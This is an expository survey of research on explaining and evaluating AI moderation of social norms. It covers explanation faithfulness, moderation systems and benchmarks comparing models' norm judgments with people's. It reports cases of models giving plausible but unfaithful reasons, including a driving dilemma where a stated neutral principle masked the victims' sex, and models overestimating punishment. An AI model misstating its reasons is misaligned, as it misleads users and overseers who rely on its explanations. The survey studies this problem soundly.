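Suppose Maya joins a baking forum, posts a photo of a flat loaf and asks what went wrong. Owen replies, "Nice photo. Maybe just buy your bread next time." A model flags his reply. A full explanation might read:

> Members of this forum expect replies about a beginner's failed loaf to suggest a cause or a fix. Nobody has written this down, but 37 of the last 40 such replies met this expectation, and members objected to two of the other three. Owen's reply, "Maybe just buy your bread next time", does not meet it, because Maya asked what went wrong and he gave her no help. Regulars do tease one another, but this is Maya's first post. Confidence in this judgment is about 70%, because Owen may have meant a friendly joke.

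A vague one might read:

> We removed this comment because it is disrespectful and harms our positive community.

Owen can contest each part of the full explanation separately:

| Part | What Owen could reply |
|---|---|
| Norm | Here are ten threads in which members enjoyed replies that were only jokes. |
| Words | You left out my next message, in which I told her to check her yeast. |
| Step | It was advice. She had mentioned that her oven was broken. |
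| Exception | Maya is my sister, and we always talk like this. |
| Confidence | If you are only 70% sure, a person should look at it. |

He can reply to the vague explanation only by saying that he was not being disrespectful. He doesn't know which sentence broke the norm, or whether the norm is against sarcasm, discouraging beginners or replying without advice, so he may break it again.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

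The full explanation could still be false. Suppose the model flagged Owen because his account is only a week old. The explanation would be plausible, in that people find it convincing, but not faithful, because it leaves out what determined the verdict. Owen might spend an hour collecting old threads that have no bearing on his case.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the verdict, and unsound if it cites something that did not. The explanation of Owen's case would be both, because it omits the age of his account and cites his remark about buying bread.

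An explanation can be faithful to how the model reached its judgment and still give a bad reason for that judgment. "The account is a week old" would not persuade anyone that Owen broke a norm, but the forum's owners could learn from it that their model needs fixing.

Fluent writing makes unfaithful explanations harder to notice. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a system that explains hate-speech verdicts in English, French and Greek. Annotators rated the English and French explanations about 4 out of 5 or higher for both content and fluency. When the verdict was wrong, the content scores fell, but the text stayed reasonably fluent. The paper also reports that explanations of wrong verdicts tended to include extra and sometimes irrelevant details, and that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

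Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a model highlights with those people highlight, but people also differ in which words they highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as normal, offensive or hateful. On a scale similar to kappa, the annotators' agreement was 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the words they highlighted to support them. A model that highlights different words from one annotator may therefore match another. Even a perfect match would show only that the explanation resembles a human one.

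### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

One test of faithfulness is to delete the words that the explanation cites and run the model again. Another is to keep only those words. Suppose the model sees Maya's post each time and gives these probabilities that Owen's reply is a violation:

| Owen's reply, as shown to the model | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.85 |
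| "Nice photo." | 0.15 |
| "Maybe just buy your bread next time." | 0.80 |

Researchers call the results comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = P(whole text) − P(text without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(whole text) − P(cited words alone)

Comprehensiveness is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and a high value is good because it means the verdict depended on the cited words. Sufficiency is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, and for this measure a low value is good. If the probability had stayed at 0.84 after the deletion, the cited words would not have been necessary, and the age of Owen's account would be a more likely reason for the verdict.

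The two measures can give different results even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose Owen had also written "You're hopeless." If the explanation cites only the remark about buying bread, deleting that remark changes little, because the insult is a violation by itself. Comprehensiveness is poor, but sufficiency is good. Citing only Tom's boast at lunch gives the opposite result. Without the boast there is no violation, so comprehensiveness is good, but the boast is harmless without Priya's bad news, so sufficiency is poor.

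*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces such conflicts to what an explanation is supposed to claim. A list of words given as an explanation can mean either that the verdict would have been different without them or that they were enough to produce it. A tester has to decide which claim matters before choosing a measure. For Owen, it is probably the first, since he wants to know whether his reply would have been acceptable without those words.

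The two measures of faithfulness can also rank models differently in practice. Muscato and colleagues compared several ways of training BERT to detect hate speech and highlight the relevant words. One version had better comprehensiveness (0.48 against 0.41), while another had better sufficiency (−0.03 against 0.07).

Deleting words is an even less reliable test for large language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a single comma may change a verdict. A text with missing words can also be so unusual that the model refuses to answer. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been deleted. A tester should therefore run each version several times and also delete the same number of uncited words for comparison.

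In another test, a reader sees the explanation without Owen's comment and has to guess the verdict. Anyone who reads that a remark "departs from this practice" will guess correctly, but a vague explanation that calls the remark "disrespectful" will also pass, because that word reveals the verdict.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found this problem in tests where a language model plays the reader. When the experimenters hid the names of the possible verdicts, an "explanation" that merely named the verdict beat every real method they tested. When they left the names visible, the reader could often ignore the explanation and rely on what it already knew about the task. A high score in either version may therefore reveal little about the explanation.

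Asking the model about a new case is more informative. The full explanation implies that Owen's reply would have been fine if Maya were a regular. If the model also flags the reply in that case, the exception in the explanation did not affect its verdict.

### How often the stated reasons are the real ones

In the largest recent study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues used new cases in this way. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions and explain their answers. Five models, including some of the 18, then predicted how each model would answer a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and whom a self-driving car should hit.

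The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that stated reasons contain information about how a model decides. But an explanation can help with a prediction and still omit an important factor, so the result does not mean that a third of explanations are faithful.

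Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. The principle sounded neutral, but the sex of the victims had evidently affected the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

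Researchers disagree about why these explanations help. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models, which they take as a sign of self-knowledge. The same tendencies may instead shape both a model's explanations and its later answers, which would make its explanations useful for prediction even without introspection.

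Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models' answers remain consistent with the reasons they give. Three Llama models and a small Mistral model read texts from five datasets, decided whether each was toxic and listed their reasons. If a model had called a text toxic, the researchers asked it whether each reason was enough on its own. If it had called the text harmless, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were still enough. The reasons looked plausible, but the models often gave inconsistent or irrelevant answers when questioned about them.

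Part of this result depends on Mothilal and colleagues' strict assumption that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient by itself. That is sensible for slurs and threats, but not for Tom's remark. The remark was inappropriate only because he boasted and Priya had just had bad news, so a model would be right not to treat either fact as sufficient.

Models can give somewhat more faithful explanations without retraining. Luo tested a removal-based method on two datasets and several model families, and it produced more faithful explanations than asking the models to be faithful.

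None of these experiments measured how often a model gives its real reason for saying that someone broke a social norm in a conversation. The closest ones, on moral dilemmas and toxic texts, suggest that the reasons models give are often informative but not reliable enough to accept without a test.

### Three ways to build an explanation

MoMoE, *Decoding the Rule Book* and ClarityEthic (Sun and colleagues) all give explanations with their verdicts. They differ most in whether the explanation played any part in reaching the verdict.

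| | MoMoE | *Decoding the Rule Book* | ClarityEthic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the verdict | Votes by small language models | A separate classifier for each subreddit | A scorer that reads only the action |
| What the reader gets | A summary of the votes and some highlighted words | A list of phrases with removal scores | A norm and a rationale for each side |
| Whether these determined the verdict | The votes did, but the highlighted words are a later guess | Yes in one version, partly in another | No |
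| Human evaluation | The researchers checked 120 explanations | None reported | 15 graduate students rated norms and rationales |

#### A rationale written from votes

MoMoE ("mixture of moderation experts") uses small language models, called experts, that each vote to keep or remove a Reddit comment after reading it and the comment before it. Goyal and colleagues built two versions. One has seven experts, each trained on a single subreddit, such as r/science or r/politics. The other has five, each trained on one broad kind of violation, such as incivility or spam.

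For each new comment, the system weights each expert by how well the comment fits that expert's speciality. It decides either by majority vote or by adding up the weights of the experts that voted for removal and removing the comment if the total is above 0.5. GPT-4o then turns the record of votes into a summary of at most 25 words, two key points and a trace for auditing.

In one published example, the summary recommends that a moderator review the comment for hate speech. The key points show that only two of five experts agreed and that "Civility and Respect" had the most weight. The trace gives the decision as "remove" with a confidence of 0.58 and lists two "salient spans": "go back to your country" and "lmao".

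The experts answer only "True" or "False", so they did not pick out those words. GPT-4o guesses the spans after the verdict, when it is prompted to find up to three passages that "likely led to the moderation outcome". The term "hate speech" is also more specific than the votes, because the civility expert's vote does not distinguish hate speech from ordinary insults or trolling.

An expert's name can be misleading. Goyal and colleagues sorted the subreddits' rules into the five kinds by hand and put r/anime's rule against explicit content under "Bad-Faith or Unsubstantiated Arguments". In the other version, a moderator of r/toronto might learn that a comment should be removed because the r/AskReddit expert voted against it. This explanation correctly identifies the source of the verdict but doesn't name any norm of r/toronto.

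The dataset for the subreddit experts contained 70,000 comments, and the one for the violation experts contained about 81,000. The researchers trained the experts on 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for testing. GPT-4o had labelled the removed comments with the rule they broke, and 87% of the labels in a sample of 140 were correct. On 30 subreddits that were not in the training data, the best version with subreddit experts had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best version with violation experts, 0.66 for the best single model trained on all the data, and 0.52 for GPT-4o.

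Removed comments made up a far higher share of these tests than they do of Reddit. Goyal and colleagues also tried the strongest version of MoMoE on two subreddits with only 5% removed comments, where its macro-F1 scores were 0.49 and 0.47. A program that never removed anything would score 0.49. MoMoE still tended to rank removed comments above the others, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.71, so a higher threshold would probably help.

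In the human evaluation, Goyal and colleagues compared 120 explanations with the vote records and judged all of them reliable. This shows that GPT-4o can summarise votes accurately, which is fairly easy, but not that the highlighted words influenced the experts. The researchers could test that by deleting the words and having the experts vote again. They acknowledge that no moderators took part in the study.

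#### Phrases that predict removal

Kim and colleagues built the explanation into the classifier. They used the same archive of removed comments from 2016–17 as MoMoE, added comments that had stayed up, and trained a separate model for each of 97 subreddits. The training sets ranged from 2,600 to 248,000 comments, half of them removed.

Each model is a version of BERT that scores a randomly chosen passage of a comment and the rest of the comment separately, then adds the scores. This forces it to learn how much a passage contributes to the total by itself.

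Take the comment "You asked a stupid question". Suppose the model gives "a stupid question" a score of 1.5 towards removal and gives the rest −0.5. The total is 1.0, which the model converts into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) = 0.73

After training, the model can score the phrase "a stupid question" on its own, which gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.82. Kim and colleagues scored phrases of one to nine words this way and compared the results across subreddits.

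In r/politics, the word "Russian" scored 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56 elsewhere, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" was a strong sign of removal. The table lists only phrases, so a person had to connect this one to the posted rule against threads about one's own team.

It also shows differences within a norm. Among personal attacks, direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged a score of 0.84, while intrusive advice averaged 0.57. Intrusive advice scored much lower in one subreddit, perhaps because its members came for advice.

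The researchers tested the models on 100 comments from each subreddit:

| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading the whole comment | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Kim and colleagues' model, two parts | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Kim and colleagues' model, three-word passages | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The three-word version averages the scores of all the three-word passages in a comment. Nothing else affects the verdict, so a list of those scores is a faithful explanation. But this version's F1 is 12 points lower than ordinary BERT's. The two-part version is almost as accurate as BERT, though its score for a short phrase accounts for only part of the verdict.

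Even a faithful explanation of a classifier may not give the moderators' reasons. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. The researchers suspect that these communities tolerate little discussion of moderators. In their data, more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" had been removed in 16% of subreddits.

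That figure probably exaggerates the intolerance. Moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit, but half of those in the balanced dataset. If the researchers calculated the rate from that dataset, 90% would correspond to roughly 32% on the live site:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

Most comments that mention a "mod" would then stay up, so a classifier that flags all of them has learned a shortcut. An auditor could find this problem much more easily in the table of phrases than in MoMoE's summaries. But the models are not given earlier messages, so the table could never show what was wrong with Tom's remark.

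#### Norms for and against

ClarityEthic generates competing norms for and against an action, which the other two systems do not. Its inputs are short descriptions of actions, not conversations. For someone who stays silent about a crime, it generated "It is bad to be a snitch" in support of staying silent and "It is good to speak up against crimes" in opposition. It gave a longer rationale for each norm, and its final judgement was against staying silent.

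Sun and colleagues built their system from small T5 language models in two stages. They used ChatGPT to write reasons for and against the actions in Moral Stories, a dataset of paired actions in which one follows a norm and the other breaks it. They trained one T5 model to write such reasons, another to condense them into a norm, and a third to decide whether to support or oppose an action. They then trained the first two models further, so that paired actions would lead to similar norms and unrelated actions to different ones.

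The system correctly judged 83.8% of 2,000 test actions from Moral Stories, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary T5 and 75.2% for GPT-4o. On ETHICS, another collection of moral judgments, it scored 76.1% and GPT-4o scored 70.1%. Much stronger models have appeared since.

But the deciding model receives only the action, not the norms that readers see, and the two generating models produce a case for each side whatever it decides. Adding norms and rationales to the deciding model's training data helped. When Sun and colleagues also gave it the generated norms when it made its decision, its accuracy fell to 82.7% on Moral Stories and 65.9% on ETHICS. With the generated rationales, it fell to 78.0% and 73.7%.

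Fifteen graduate students each rated the norms for 20 actions on a scale from 1 to 3. ClarityEthic's norms scored 2.42 for plausibility and 2.28 for relevance, while GPT-4o's scored 2.50 and 2.08. The raters' agreement on ClarityEthic's norms was low (kappas of 0.30 and 0.17), which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to most raters choosing the same score. On ETHICS, raters found ClarityEthic's rationales more concise than ChatGPT's (2.90 against 2.26) and about as plausible.

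Sun and colleagues describe the norms as plausible explanations, and the ratings support that description. The explanations would be more useful if they included a reason why one norm outweighs the other. Owen would learn that beginners deserve help and that a little teasing is fine, but not why the forum put help first.

### Who the explanation is for

A moderator with 200 flags to review needs a short explanation, such as MoMoE's summary, because they already know the community's norms and mainly want to find the doubtful cases. Owen has only one case and needs more detail, including the exception, to decide whether to appeal and what to do differently. An auditor is less interested in Owen's case than in patterns across thousands of verdicts, such as a classifier flagging every mention of a moderator.

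Institutions can be required to explain a judgment to the person judged. In the United States, as Shanklin and colleagues describe, a lender that refuses a loan must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules aim to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their applications.

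Both aims apply to Owen's case. If the forum's model actually flagged him for his new account, a polite note about helping beginners would hide the reason and teach him the wrong lesson. A bare list of factors would not be enough either, because a newcomer may not see what is wrong with a joke as readily as a loan applicant can guess why a low income counts against them.

An explanation meant for several readers usually has to be rewritten for each of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a good use for language models, but warn that a model may add or omit causes. They recommend using fixed formats and checking the result against the original. MoMoE has a fixed format, but GPT-4o's salient spans still add a cause that was not in the record of votes.

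### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that language model explanations based on a claim's content and social context helped people detect misinformation.

Explanations can also make people trust a model when they should not. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their decisions did not become noticeably more accurate, and they were worse at telling the AI's good predictions from its bad ones than they were without explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining the logic. It proposes showing supportive explanations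 mainly to users who trust the AI too little.

The form of the explanation seems to matter. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and showed how it affected the verdict. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who got no explanation. Specific evidence may make it easier to spot a bad argument, which is a reason to quote Owen's words instead of summarising his attitude. According to the study, though, a system could still mislead people by choosing its evidence selectively.

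The study closest to norm enforcement is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). It examines people who report illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. One group used "evaluative AI", a design that generally gives people evidence for and against their options instead of a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, this group classified content more accurately, but their written reasons were not reliably better. A moderator with such a tool might make fewer mistakes and still send a user a vague explanation.

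None of these experiments tested moderators deciding whether someone broke a community's norms. A useful experiment would give moderators both correct and incorrect flags, each with either no explanation, a persuasive summary, or the norm and the quoted words. It should report accuracy on the incorrect flags separately, because an explanation that helps only when the model is right will also make its false alarms harder to catch.

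## Agreement between models and people on familiar norms

A model can give its real reason for a verdict that few people would share. To measure how often models and people agree, several teams have tested both on norms that most adults already know, such as not singing at a job interview. Models do very well on some of these tests, but the scores depend heavily on what the model has to predict and on how the researchers handle disagreement among people.

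### Predicting the average American

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. This gave them 555 scenarios. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

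The models instead had to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, to two decimal places. The team ran the prompt five times for each scenario and averaged the answers. They then calculated each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the human averages. They calculated the same figure for each person from that person's own ratings.

| Model | Mean absolute error | People it beat | People it beat with whole numbers only |
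|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because people could only answer in whole numbers. The paper's abstract takes GPT-4.5's figure from one column and the other models' figures from the other, which exaggerates GPT-4.5's lead.

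### Why the average is a favourable target

The models competed with individual people, who are at a disadvantage when the right answers are whatever people typically say. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, says this scoring makes the game "rigged in favor of humans", but that would be true only if the models had competed with humanity as a whole.

Suppose five people rate three scenarios and a model estimates the averages. All the numbers are invented.

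| | Eating on a bus | Singing in a park | Phoning at a family dinner | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Dev | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Eli | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Average of the five | 5 | 7 | 2 | |
| Model | 5.6 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.50 |

The model never matches the average exactly, while Chloe, Ben and Dev each match it once. The model's ratings are still closer to the average overall than any of the five people's, because everyone has a few opinions that differ from the average. Ana minds eating on buses more than the others do, but this doesn't mean she is wrong about the norm. If someone asked her what most people think, she might well say 5.

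Opinions in the real study varied a lot. The published standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. A typical participant's rating would therefore differ from the average by roughly 1.6 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's error.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of the shared norm, not just a personal preference. This seems partly right, since a man who loves singing can still rate it as inappropriate in church. But they accept that the difference between the tasks is a limitation, and suggest asking people to predict the average rating too. Without those predictions, the study can't show that models understand norms better than people do.

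The models accurately estimate what Americans on average find appropriate. GPT-5's estimates explained 91% of the variation in the human averages, and GPT-4.5's explained 89%. Either model is a better guide to whether most Americans would object to something than the personal opinion of one random American. The way models learn may explain this. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that training combines what a vast number of people have written, and that a model's answers therefore resemble those of the average contributor.

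However, the scenarios are only a few words long. The one closest to Tom's remark at lunch is talking at a family dinner, which leaves out everything that made the remark tactless. Knowing a norm is also different from following it, as Haggstrom stresses. The results cover only one country, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that newer models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Models also can't learn a norm from text if nobody has written about it.

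### Errors that models share

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did, and mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points less acceptable.

Strimling and colleagues suggest that models overrate kissing in cinemas because films and novels romanticise it, and underrate mumbling there because it has a bad reputation, even though it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the models also underrated reading in church, perhaps because they interpreted it as reading a novel rather than a hymn book, while GPT-5 overrated it. These explanations are guesses, and the wording of the scenarios may have caused some of the errors.

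Shared errors are a problem for anyone who uses several models as a jury. *Wisdom from Diversity*, a study of biased responses to headlines, found that simply averaging several models' answers can make biases worse because the models are too alike. Groups that included both people and models did better. With correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, a jury of models would cancel out some of the models' mistakes about norms, but it probably wouldn't correct the mistake about mumbling.

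### Expecting punishment where people expect none

Rai and colleagues ran their survey, in which people mostly expected strangers to do nothing about misconduct, as part of a test of language models. The 450 scenarios came from *Social Chemistry* and included offences such as wearing a brother's underwear. Six models predicted how the offender and various observers would feel, what the observers would do and what they should do. Three were large commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were smaller open ones.

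The models expected far more punishment than people did, mainly through gossip and verbal confrontation. The open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The models shifted from gossip to confrontation when asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, whereas people preferred restraint in both cases. The commercial models predicted more inaction from strangers than from friends, but still underestimated it.

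Rai and colleagues also reduced the task to a yes-or-no question about whether an observer would punish the offender. The models' average F1 was 0.8 when the observer was a relative or close friend, 0.7 for an acquaintance and 0.48 for a stranger. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.69 and 0.56 for the first two.)

Some of this fall probably occurs because strangers are less likely to punish. The survey answers imply that roughly 78% of close observers and 40% of strangers would punish the offender. At those rates, a program that always predicted punishment would have an F1 of 0.88 for close observers and 0.57 for strangers. The direct comparison of answers is therefore better evidence of a bias towards punishment than the F1 scores.

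Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite mistakes. When predicting strangers' emotional reactions, Claude was more cautious (precision 0.80, recall 0.73) than Llama 4 Scout (precision 0.69, recall 0.96).

### Recognising a violation and judging how much it matters

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness of the scenarios much as people did. They could evidently recognise the violations, so their difficulty was in predicting what would follow.

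People often expected strangers to disapprove more than close observers but punish less. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions they expected from strangers and 47% of those they expected from close observers. Rai and colleagues explain this difference by standing, the extent to which others accept a person's right to intervene. A sister can tell her brother off, but a stranger who told him off on a bus might also be breaking a norm.

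The models linked the observer's emotion to punishment much more tightly than people did. As the emotion grew stronger, people's expectation of punishment rose gradually, while several models treated punishment as almost certain once the emotion was moderately strong.

A waiter who overheard Tom boasting about his flat might think worse of him than Lena does, but it would be odd for the waiter to say so. A model that treats every violation as a reason for somebody to object would give the waiter bad advice. If it moderated a forum, it would send warnings about remarks that the members would have let pass, and a user who asked it how friends would react to a mistake might expect more anger than the friends would show.

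Rai and colleagues suspect that text on the internet contains more outrage than restraint and that developers reward models for taking a clear stand, but they tested neither explanation. Their study also measured what Americans expect observers to do, not what observers actually do, and some scenarios had only three raters. But because people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, a comparison with real behaviour might make the models look even more punitive.

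### Advice from a Danish radio panel

Ratings and multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but people rarely ask a chatbot to rate something from 0 to 9. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses requests for advice instead. It takes 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of usually three guests, many of them celebrities, discusses listeners' problems. In one dilemma, a man's wife wears headphones almost all the time, even when their children are talking to her.

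Each model received only the dilemma, in Danish, and a question such as "What should I do?" Another model then split its answer into separate courses of action and marked each as advised or not advised. The team did the same with the panel's discussion, which yielded about eight courses of action per dilemma. A third model identified which courses of action appeared in both the answer and the discussion.

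If M is the number of suggestions from the model, P the number from the panel, A the number of matching pairs on which the two agree and C the number on which they conflict, the scores are

stated agreement = A / (M + P)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

Suppose the panel discusses five ways of dealing with the headphones and the model discusses seven, four of which match the panel's. Both recommend three of these four, but the model also recommends the fourth, hiding the headphones, while the panel advises against it. Stated agreement is 3/12 = 0.25, explicit agreement is 3/4 = 0.75, and the overall score is their average, 0.50.

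| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

Mistral Small was clearly ahead of the other models, including the much larger Mistral Large. The next three were too close to rank, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, was last.

Stated agreement penalises long answers, so this result doesn't show that the small model knows Danish norms best. If the model in the example added eight sensible suggestions that the panel never discussed, its stated agreement would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 and its overall score from 0.50 to 0.45. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gave shorter, vaguer advice, while Mistral Large tended to produce long lists of instructions.

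If each suggestion can match only one other, the highest possible overall score would be 0.75, because two identical lists of five would have a stated agreement of 5/10. A second panel's score on the same dilemmas would help show how much agreement to expect from people.

People checked 300 of the automatically extracted dilemmas and found a problem in about a quarter, most often missing information that could have changed their advice. The matching was more reliable, with problems in 4% of 1,095 pairs, but Gemma 3 27B did the matching and was also one of the models evaluated. Nobody has tested whether the final scores agree with people's judgement of the advice.

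The panel is an imperfect standard too. Guests on a popular radio programme may avoid unpopular opinions, and the producers probably choose entertaining problems over typical ones. Still, the test is closer than ratings are to how people use chatbots, and it allows conditional answers, which good advice about norms often needs.

### Thirty stories and thirty comic strips

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) reports the highest scores, on one of the smallest tests. It covers five very familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six stories of about 100 words. In two, someone follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone breaks it and gets away with it, gets gentle advice or gets scolded.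 In the last, a bystander scolds the offender and punishes the people who looked on without objecting. GPT-4o then turned each story into a four-panel comic strip.

Five models answered eight questions about each story and each strip. Two asked for the norm and the person it applied to. The other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had broken the norm at the start. Each percentage in the table is based on 240 answers.

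| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% (237 right) | 92.5% (222 right) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97.5% (234 right) | 85.4% (205 right) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% (about 221 right) | 76.7% (184 right) |

The other two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3 14B, also did worse on images. Newer models would probably do better.

The 240 answers provide less evidence than 240 independent answers would. A model that misreads a story may get several answers wrong at once, so the test is closer in size to one with 30 independent items. A program that answered "no" to every yes-or-no question would also be right 69% of the time, because many of the questions ask about things that most versions of a story don't contain. For example, only one of the six versions contains praise, and only one contains gentle advice.

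The models scored lowest on the story about the passive bystanders. It involves a metanorm, a norm about how people should enforce other norms. To understand the story, a model has to identify the violation, the person who objects to it and the others who do not. Median accuracy across text and images was 96% on stories about ordinary violations, 91% on stories in which someone followed the norm, and 75% on the metanorm stories, which means getting two of the eight questions wrong. There were only five metanorm stories in each format, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

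Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. Outsiders who checked the stories for two of the norms gave the same answers at least 96% of the time. Such high agreement is plausible because the norms are familiar and the stories were written to make the answer clear.

### When people disagree

Such clear cases avoid the problem of choosing a right answer when people disagree. Averaging people's ratings can hide the disagreement. Suppose ten people rate how acceptable a joke is from 0 to 9. If five rate it 4 and five rate it 5, the average is 4.5 and everybody has mild doubts. The average is also 4.5 if five rate it 0 and five rate it 9, but then half the group is appalled and the other half sees nothing wrong. A model that predicts 4.5 gets a perfect score in both cases, but someone deciding whether to tell the joke can't know from that prediction whether half the group would be appalled.

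A norm is a shared expectation, so in the second case the ten people as a whole have no norm about the joke, though each half may have one. The most accurate verdict would be that the joke breaks one half's norm and not the other's, but few tests accept such an answer.

Some researchers remove disagreement between people before testing models. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), a person gives a robot an ambiguous order, such as "hand me the spatula" when there are clean and dirty ones. The team wrote 120 such questions, each with an expected answer based on a norm, and 210 people helped check them. The team kept only the 51 questions in which the expected object won or tied the vote. Even on these, 31–65% of the answers named that object alone, depending on the norm, and kappa never exceeded 0.22. The team then generated 9,000 variations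 of these questions, each with one right answer. A model marked wrong on one of them may have given an answer that many of the participants would also have given.

Another approach is to test models only where people largely agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) counts a preference as a consensus if at least 80% of the ten people asked share it. When agreement was below 90%, the largest models leaned the same way as the people in only about 80–85% of cases, and some small models did barely better than chance. The threshold makes errors more meaningful, because siding with two people against eight is hard to excuse, but it also excludes the more divisive cases, where someone is most likely to need advice.

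In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models match the split in people's verdicts. They took 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 commenters' verdicts from a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each model for as many verdicts as the commenters had given and compared the share on each side. For example, if 60% of the commenters' verdicts and 90% of the model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is 0.30.

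The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, and a panel of different models did slightly better at 0.22. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were evenly divided, the gap grew to 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. In those cases, models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually that the act was acceptable, so a user would have seen little sign that half of the commenters disapproved.

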